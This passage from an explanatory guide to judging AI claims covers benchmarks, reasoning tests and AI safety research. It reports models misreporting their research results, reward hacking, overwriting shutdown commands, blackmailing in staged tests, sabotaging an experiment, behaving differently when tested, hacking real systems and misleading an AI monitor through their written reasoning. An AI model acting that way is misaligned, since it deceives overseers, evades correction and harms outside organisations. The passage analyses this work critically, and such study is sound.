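Model A's hallucination rate is three times model B's, but it gives only 50% more false answers in total, and when it does answer, it is slightly more reliable than B. Its rate is so much higher largely because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left in the rate's denominator.

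Astra resembles model A. Artificial Analysis ranks it second for accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. If we assume it got 65% of the questions right, roughly a quarter of the answers it gave would be false. That is too many for a lawyer to rely on the answers unchecked, but anyone who writes that Astra "makes things up 59% of the time" has misread the measure.

A nearly useless model can have the lowest hallucination rate, since a model that always declines to answer would score zero. In the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate is a useful measure of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but it has to be read alongside the model's accuracy.

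Rates published at different times can also come from different tests. Artificial Analysis gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51% in September, but in October the firm removed the questions that had become too easy or public and added new ones. Comparing that 51% with the newer model's 59% therefore doesn't show whether the newer model guesses more.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles get hard enough. The seven questions lead to a narrower conclusion than the one many people drew, which was that the result proved such models don't really reason.

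"The Illusion of Thinking" tested whether models could write out a full list of correct moves for four puzzles without running any code. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The paper also tested versions of the same models that didn't reason at length first. These did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones.

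Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, objected to the set-up. A tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, or some 328,000 tokens at about 10 tokens a move. That is five times the limit, so the models could not write out the answer. Another puzzle involved getting pairs of people across a river under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, yet the models got zero for not finding one. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

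These objections were good, and the revised version of the Apple paper drops the towers above 12 disks and the impossible crossings. But they don't explain the main result. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short. Shojaee and colleagues reply that at eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. That looks much more like a mistake than a decision to save space.

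School arithmetic is enough to test whether the models failed only because a long list of moves gives more chances for a random slip. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Suppose it got 95% of those lists right and was equally likely to slip at any move. Its chance of getting one move right would then be 0.95^(1/31), or about 99.8%, and it should have solved eight disks, which take 255 moves, about two thirds of the time. It hardly ever did, so the length of the list doesn't fully explain the failures. The researchers also found that giving the models the method didn't help.

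So Shojaee and colleagues at Apple seem right that reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out a long procedure without tools. But the models could write a program that solves the puzzle, so this weakness doesn't show that they couldn't reason. The researchers reply that allowing programs would defeat the purpose of the test, as a calculator would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. That reply is fair if the question is what a model can do unaided, but it doesn't help a hospital manager who wants to know whether a product, tools included, can do a job.

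Later results favour the narrower reading. In November 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already out when the Apple paper appeared, and a scaffold that asked for one move at a time and took a vote on each. The researchers supplied the method, so the result shows that the model could carry out a solution, not that it could devise one. By the end of 2026, though, newer models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The Apple paper suggested that models might be hitting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but it is no longer good evidence for that claim.

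### Epoch AI's research test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) answers "Not yet". Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for post-training. The target was SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared each AI's gains with SDPO's.

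GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules. Even that part seems to be copied from earlier techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If a useless method beats the old one half the time by luck, the best of five runs will beat it 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of the time. The records of their work show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the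 reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A reader would have caught this, in a paper by humans too, by asking how many runs the reported score was picked from.

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper, a problem known as contamination. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and it even searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO". Its score therefore can't count as invention. The newer models still fell short of the original result, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

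Epoch AI's design deals well with most of the seven questions. Epoch AI is an outside tester, gave the models a serious budget, and checked what they had seen. The weak point is the comparison with SDPO, a single method that the researchers could choose because it had already worked. Plenty of human teams with the same computing budget would also have failed to find something as good, and the test doesn't show how many. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies of a different design, which makes the result more believable, though three projects is still a small number.

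AI can speed up AI research even if it can't do a whole project alone, which is what Epoch AI tested. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which people worked with AI on a script for fine-tuning models. People using Fable 5 got as far with about 4.4 hours of human work as others did in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, which is 1.8 times as fast. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says she thinks this already crosses a threshold that Anthropic set for "dramatic acceleration".

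A legislator could hear both that AI can't do AI research and that it has doubled the speed of AI research. Asking what each tester measured is enough to see that both can be true, because a company can do research twice as fast with AI while people still choose the projects and check the results.

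## What else is needed to judge a claim about AI safety?

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, but a safety claim also depends on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do without being asked. Almost any chatbot can write a blackmail letter for a novelist, which is harmless. It would be alarming if an AI agent with access to a company's email sent one unprompted, and no mathematics score can show whether it would. Researchers use several concepts to discuss such behaviour, but a deep learning course may not cover any of them.

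### Ideas that a deep learning course may leave out

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because training can reward only what developers can score. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to solve customers' problems, but scores it by how satisfied they are when each chat ends. Training may produce a chatbot that promises refunds the company never pays. The definition also leaves open whose intentions count when the developer, the user and the public want different things, so a company that calls its model "aligned" should say whose intentions it means and how it checked that the model follows them.

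Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers asked models to beat a strong chess program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of its games. A model can pick up such habits without any ill will, but they may spread to other situations. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models in the test attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

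Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same intermediate steps to be useful for very different goals. An agent that books flights and an agent that looks for cancer drugs will both fail if someone switches them off halfway, and both could do more with extra money and computer access. Either might therefore resist a shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. The argument assumes that the agent pursues its goal persistently and works out what would help. Whether a particular model does this is an empirical question.

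The evidence on that question is hard to interpret. In one test, experimenters gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues point out that any model may waver between contradictory instructions. A model may also waver if a prompt tells it to recommend one dessert but adds that another is better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The comparison is less convincing for the runs in which the prompt explicitly told the model not to interfere.

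*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking that included a threat of shutdown. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, but the threat left it almost unchanged at 67%. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on self-preservation, though the result is only suggestive because the researchers did this analysis after the ones they had planned.

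Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them. These methods matter most for work that no program can check, such as a plan for reorganising a hospital. In one approach, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's work and a person judges whether each flaw is real, which is usually easier than finding it. This fails if the second model misses the same flaws as the first, or if it accepts the first model's faulty justifications.

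### When a model detects a test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that engineers had deliberately written to recognise emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model may learn something similar in training, because its training text discusses AI tests and much of its training consists of artificial tasks. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

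*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test that gave two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester could make Fable 5.2 look far more honest just by mentioning the test.

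Safety tests can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. What a model believes a test is about may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

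Companies have begun to publish figures on evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high on it, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader knows that the awareness may have distorted the audit but can't correct for it.

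### What AI experts know about safety

Many people who build AI don't know these ideas well either. The main evidence is a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed it to 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the invitations went to people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with about 100 going to PhD students and roughly 20 to Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field was working.

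The respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts and four safety concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table shows the average answers to five of the nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

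| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
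| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the "controllable tool" cluster think future AIs will be tools without goals, and they also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn the systems off. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect AIs to have self-preservation drives, and they also tend to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. But these are only correlations between answers, and many people don't fit either cluster. For example, 77% said that researchers should be concerned and 43% said that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% said both.

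The survey's most quotable figure is wrong in its abstract, which gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the idea "well" or "a fair amount". Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and more if anyone chose "heard of it". The gap in knowledge is still large, since only 2% had never heard of, or had only heard of, logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But experts who don't know the term may still have thought of the idea. About half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is close to what the term means.

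Field also found that people who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. The square of that is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, against 41% of the rest, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, against 41% of the others. This smaller gap might be chance, because the first group had only about 23 people, which makes its figure uncertain by about 19 points either way.

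Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments. The data can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers alone may also account for much of the pattern, since they know the terms and presumably chose the field because they thought it important. They made up 9.3% of the sample, or at most ten people, and their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which is consistent with seven respondents. Reading about the risks did not significantly change participants' answers, but they spent only a few minutes on a short passage, which is a weak test of what an education might do.

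Only about one in ten of the people invited took part in the survey, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general. They also predate AI's mathematical work in 2026, which could have changed some minds about how far away AGI is. Even so, if a distinguished engineer dismisses a safety argument, a reporter should ask what the engineer thinks the argument is, because the survey suggests that skill at building models doesn't guarantee familiarity with it.

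### How much of the argument is technical?

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day supplant people. Some sceptics think such early warnings undermine modern ones. They argue that if someone could make the case for disaster before there were computers, it can't depend on how deep learning works, and that the technical discussion hides an older intuition that artificial minds are alien and threatening.

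It seems possible to judge the claim that AI *could* be very dangerous without knowing any machine learning, because the idea that something much cleverer than people might displace them isn't technical. The claim that disaster is *likely* needs more support, and some of it has to come from facts about the systems people are building. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made one of the starkest predictions of extinction, but they limited it to superintelligence built with something like current techniques. New knowledge can also strengthen or weaken an old fear. People feared lightning long before they knew it was electrical, but that knowledge showed them how to protect churches from it.

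Some arguments depend heavily on a technical premise. One is the argument for expecting scheming, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in a 2023 report. A model that wants to help people will behave well in training, but so will a model that wants almost anything else, if it works out that its developers would change it for behaving badly. There are far more possible models like that than models that want to help, so training seems more likely to produce one of them.

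To estimate how likely training is to produce an honest model, one needs to know which models training favours, as well as how many of each kind are possible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 possible models would do equally well in training, and that 10 are honest and 990 are schemers. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of an honest one is 1%. But if training is 1,000 times as likely to produce any given honest model as any given schemer, the chance is 10,000 ÷ 10,990, or about 91%.

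Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in 2024, pointing out that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks can't generalise, since far more functions memorise the training data than capture the pattern in it. Networks do generalise, probably because training tends to find simple functions. That is a good reply to the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that models will be honest. Honesty may be the simpler solution, because a schemer has to plan a deception on top of doing its task. But a crude goal such as "gain more computing power" may be simpler for a network to represent than everything people mean by being helpful. Until researchers know which kind of simplicity training tends to produce, it is too early to be confident either way.

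A legislator deciding whether to require companies to test for scheming doesn't need to know whether AI models scheme, because the possibility is enough to justify testing. A grant-maker choosing between two research projects on scheming may well need to understand the premise that models scheme, since one project could test it well and the other could take it for granted.

### A staged test and four real incidents

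Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) put models from many developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, the model learned that an employee who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's "Teaching Claude why" gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

The incidents in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment were unplanned and happened during hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models got into systems belonging to real organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

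A reader of either study should start with what the researchers told the model to do. Nobody told Opus 4 to blackmail anyone, but Summerfield and colleagues note that the story put strong pressure on it and closed off other ways to meet its goal. They compare such a model to an actor who plays a character that locks up dissidents, which doesn't show how the actor behaves off stage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the follow-up work, suggests a partly similar explanation, that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a related scenario, it misbehaved more when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. This explanation is only mildly comforting, because an AI agent that slips into a villain's role while it controls a real mailbox could still do harm.

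In the real incidents, the prompts asked for an attack and didn't specify which systems were off limits. The misconduct was to carry on when the evidence suggested that the targets were real. One model recognised this and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

The two studies also show how much a frequency depends on its denominator. The 96% for Opus 4 is a share of runs in a scenario that researchers designed to provoke misconduct. As *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out, such experiments can't establish how common the behaviour is in real use. For the incidents, several rates are available:

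- In July Anthropic reported three incidents, which comprised six runs, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one in 23,500.
- After finding a fourth incident, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million.
- When researchers recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

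The wider search included a lot of work unrelated to hacking, so the figure of one in 69 million makes the models look safer than they were. The simulation probably makes them look more dangerous than they were, because it used an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour. The most useful number would be how often a model attacks a real system when it has the means, an impossible task and signs that the target is real. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

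Readers also need something to compare a frequency with. In one version of the 2025 test, Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. In the 2026 simulation, by contrast, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that their surroundings were fake. Both patterns make some sense, because an attack on an imaginary computer hurts nobody, while blackmail in a test of ethics would count against the model. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the supposed purpose of a test matters. Neither pattern proves that the statements caused the behaviour, because a model may state whatever would excuse what it was going to do anyway.

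Anthropic ran into that problem with the real incidents. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the July report warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Even so, the company at first concluded from Claude's written reasoning that it had attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. By September, researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote.

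The same written reasoning misled a safeguard, an AI monitor that read both the actions and the reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the incident, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. A company that promises to have one AI monitor another should therefore say whether it has tested the monitor against a model whose written reasoning excuses its actions.

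How far a result generalises is often the hardest thing to judge. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. In experiments on the older Sonnet 4, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios cut misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples that included ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the model on a broader set of alignment measures, so it could hide a problem without fixing it. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well on the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and improved the broader measures too. Later models were not trained on the test-like scenarios, so their perfect scores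 are better evidence, although their pretraining data may have included accounts of the blackmail study.

Other failures turned up after the blackmail stopped. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional research project in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such figures, because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing only some of the models. The samples are also small. By the arithmetic for benchmark scores, 11 out of 20 is 55%, give or take about 22 points, and a model that misbehaves 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of a clean record over 20 runs.

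Anthropic argues that behaviour like that in the real incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards. That is plausible for the attacks, but the recklessness behind them seems more general, because Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its simulated environment in about 60% of runs on coding tasks unrelated to hacking, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

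Part of the explanation is a decision that a reader can follow without technical knowledge. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate obstacles instead of getting around them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake. It has also agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, which is important because most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents.

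## Can deep learning be understood without doing the exercises?

Deep learning courses usually make students derive formulas and write programs, on the theory that nobody understands a method without having used it. This work can take hundreds of hours, and a non-specialist who only wants to judge claims would like to skip it. The best evidence that people can skip it comes from a sociologist who spent years among physicists without learning to do physics.

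### The sociologist and the physicists

The idea of interactional expertise, the fluency people gain by talking with specialists, depends on distinguishing a community's language from its practice. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) accept that a community needs both, because its language would decay if nobody did the work. But they argue that an individual can understand the work through the language alone, and then make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. Peer reviewers and managers of large projects do something similar when they assess work they couldn't do themselves.

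From the mid-1990s, Harry Collins spent about a decade going to nearly every conference and workshop on gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that accelerating masses produce, but he couldn't do the calculations or help to build the detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of how well he understood the field. A physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a gravitational-wave physicist, and nine other physicists tried to tell from the answers which was which. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

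The organisers made the test easier to pass by banning mathematical questions and editing the answers to remove obvious signs of style. This hardly matters here, because judging a claim about AI seldom requires algebra. A better objection comes from the physicist Alan Sokal, a well-known critic of the sociology of science. According to a news report that Collins quotes, Sokal was struck by Collins's skill in physics but thought it wouldn't be enough for more ambitious research on science.

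In 2015 Collins took a more elaborate test with eight new questions. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

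The three astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and the best of them had relied on seminars, papers read for review committees, and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. Most non-specialists will never read that much about AI, yet the astronomers averaged 2.4 points per answer, where 2 meant "unconvincing". The groups are tiny, so the gap between their score and Collins's is only weak evidence that conversation taught him something that reading hadn't taught them.

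### Why books are not enough

Collins and Evans argue that interactional expertise takes long immersion in specialists' talk and can't be gained from the press, popular books or an ordinary classroom. Their standard example is the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism. Many cared deeply and had read a lot, but they couldn't tell which papers the specialists took seriously.

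Written sources often leave out whether specialists take a paper seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked gravitational waves he claimed to have found to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looks like a candidate for a Nobel Prize. When the sociologist Harry Collins asked around, he discovered that he was the only person who had read it. The others had ignored it because Weber had lost so much credibility.

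People also learn what to ask next by talking to specialists. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish reasoned that a 40-metre prototype already had noise low enough for the full-size detectors, whose length alone would provide the remaining hundredfold gain in sensitivity. A reader could follow this reasoning without thinking to ask, as Collins did, whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of putting more light into the detector that the full-size version would need. It hadn't, so the new arrangement might bring new noise. Barish agreed, but called this "technical" noise, which hard work could fix.

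Collins later offered this exchange to readers as a test. Anyone who could follow Barish's point but couldn't think of a good reply understood less than Collins did, however clear the explanation had seemed. The same test works for AI. Someone who can follow a company's account of how it tested a model, but can't think of anything to ask about it, has only a limited understanding of it.

Interactional expertise also fades. When Collins marked the other answers in 2015, he mistook the physicists' correct explanation of why a future detector should go underground for an error, because he was relying on one that had been correct ten years earlier. Deep learning changes much faster, so a reporter who spent 2024 talking with researchers and then moved to another beat would already need to catch up somewhat.

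So a person can understand a technical field without practising it, but few people can take Collins's route. A reporter who covers AI full time could follow part of it, while a judge with one AI case could not. It surely takes less conversation to assess ordinary claims about AI than to pass as a physicist, but nobody has measured how much. Conversation probably helps partly because the other person notices the learner's mistakes, which a good exercise can also reveal but a book can't.

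### A thousand physics problems

Not all exercises build understanding. In *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (2002), Kim and Pak asked physics students how many textbook problems they had solved. The estimates ranged from 300 to 2,900 and averaged about 1,500. The students could handle the formulas and the mathematics, but many still had well-known misunderstandings of basic mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

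The study shows that people can become good at a calculation without understanding what it describes. Similarly, a student could work out gradients all day and still believe that a network with no errors on its training data must do well on new cases. But the study doesn't show that exercises are useless. Every student had solved at least 300 problems, so we can't tell whether the first 50 helped, and there was no group that only read.

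### Why an explanation can feel like understanding

One reason to do exercises is that people tend to think they understand a mechanism better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the things worked, and their ratings fell. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

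People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than they overestimated their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the same overestimation in experts. Anyone learning about neural networks is at risk of it, because the useful part of the subject is mostly mechanism.

Using a device often may make people more likely to overestimate how well they understand it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate something with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel that they know how it works because they know how to use it.

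Good explanations can still leave people thinking they understand more than they do. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who understand what they can see of something tend to assume they also understand what causes it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a closer example, an experiment in which Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of an AI system's decisions. The people felt that they understood the system, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

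Most of this research measured how people rated their own understanding, not how well they judged claims. But the two are linked, because people who don't notice a gap in their knowledge have no reason to ask about it. Someone who has just read about large language models can check for a gap in a few minutes by trying to explain, step by step, how a chatbot can refer to something the user typed ten minutes ago. If their explanation involves the model changing its parameters during the chat, they have found a gap.

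### Practice against reading

Trying to recall something, which psychologists call retrieval practice, helps people remember it later. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had one group of students read a short passage in four sessions. Another group read it in one session and spent the other three writing down what they could recall. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered 83% of the passage, compared with 71% for the other group. A week later, the rereaders remembered 40%, compared with 61% for the other group. The rereaders had also been more confident that they would remember it.

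Judging a press release takes more than remembering a passage, so it matters whether the benefit of practice carries over to new questions. Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard combined 122 experiments on this in 2018 and found an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 66% of those who hadn't practised. The benefit was weak, however, for material that students had read but not practised, so practising the definition of "token" probably won't help much with questions about benchmarks.

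In a 2016 study of more than 12,500 students in four online courses, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues compared doing practice activities with watching and reading. They estimated that practice had about six times the effect of reading. Keen students do more of everything, so the researchers looked at each unit of a course separately. Practice in a unit predicted results on that unit better than practice in the units before or after it. General keenness can't easily explain this, because a keen student would practise throughout. However, the students weren't randomly assigned to practise or read.

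This "doer effect" is a fairly weak reason for making everyone learn to program, though people sometimes cite it as one. The activities in these courses were mostly short questions with immediate feedback, and the researchers measured success on the courses' own tests, which covered the same material. The studies give a non-specialist good reason to answer questions about what they read, but they provide little evidence about whether to write a neural network in Python. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone became better at judging claims.

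### Courses with and without building

Shehu compares several ways universities have tried to solve this problem. Yale's "Artificial Intelligence for Future Presidents" explains the technology through analogies and demonstrations, without programming or mathematics. The University of Texas at Austin began with a one-credit course of weekly guest lectures. Its organisers found that the lectures didn't fit together and the readings were often too hard, and they graded students mainly on attendance.

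Austin's longer replacement also avoids programming, but it includes many exercises. Students write out algorithms in plain language, train a classifier with Teachable Machine, a point-and-click tool, and compare chatbots. They finish with an essay on the ethics of an AI tool. The 180 students who rated the course gave it 4.34 out of 5 for interest, but that rating doesn't measure what they learned.

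Shehu's own course at George Mason University, UNIV 182, goes further. Students start with Teachable Machine and move on to ready-made notebooks, which are web pages that mix text with runnable code. They change settings, run the code and record the results, with very little programming. In one assignment, they train an image classifier and study which parts of a picture affect the classifier's answer. In the team experiment on chatbots, they mark the answers and the explanations separately.

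Of the 38 students enrolled in autumn 2025, 33 passed. Shehu reports that only 10% of the first homework assignments traced an ethical problem to a specific technical choice, while two thirds of the final projects did so in detail. In the third homework, 70% of students distinguished how fluent an AI's output was from whether it was right. This last result is the most encouraging for judging claims, because the assignment differed from the chatbot test in which students first met the idea.

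But all this evidence comes from the instructor's own coding of student work, with no comparison group, and some of the progress may come from how Shehu measured it. The first homework was individual, whereas the final projects came from six teams, so "two thirds" means four teams, and one strong member may be enough for a team to do well. The scale also shifted, so the share of low-level reasoning would have fallen somewhat even if the students had learned nothing. Shehu counted general worries about AI as the lowest level of reasoning in the first homework, but as the next level up in a debate a week later. In the final project, even superficial work counted as "analysis", which is one level higher still.

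Shehu found that by the third homework, after the course had covered attention and transformers, most students still couldn't connect the faults they noticed to attention, the loss or the training objective. But more than half ran their own controlled tests, which the assignment hadn't required. If that pattern holds elsewhere, hands-on work teaches people to test a system sooner than it teaches them to explain one, which would suit a reporter or an official well.

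None of these courses gave its students the same test of judging claims, so nobody can say which of them teaches it best.

### Which exercises are worth the time

The word "exercises" covers very different kinds of work. The times below are rough estimates for someone who knows school algebra and has never programmed.

| Exercise | What it gives a judge of claims | Time |
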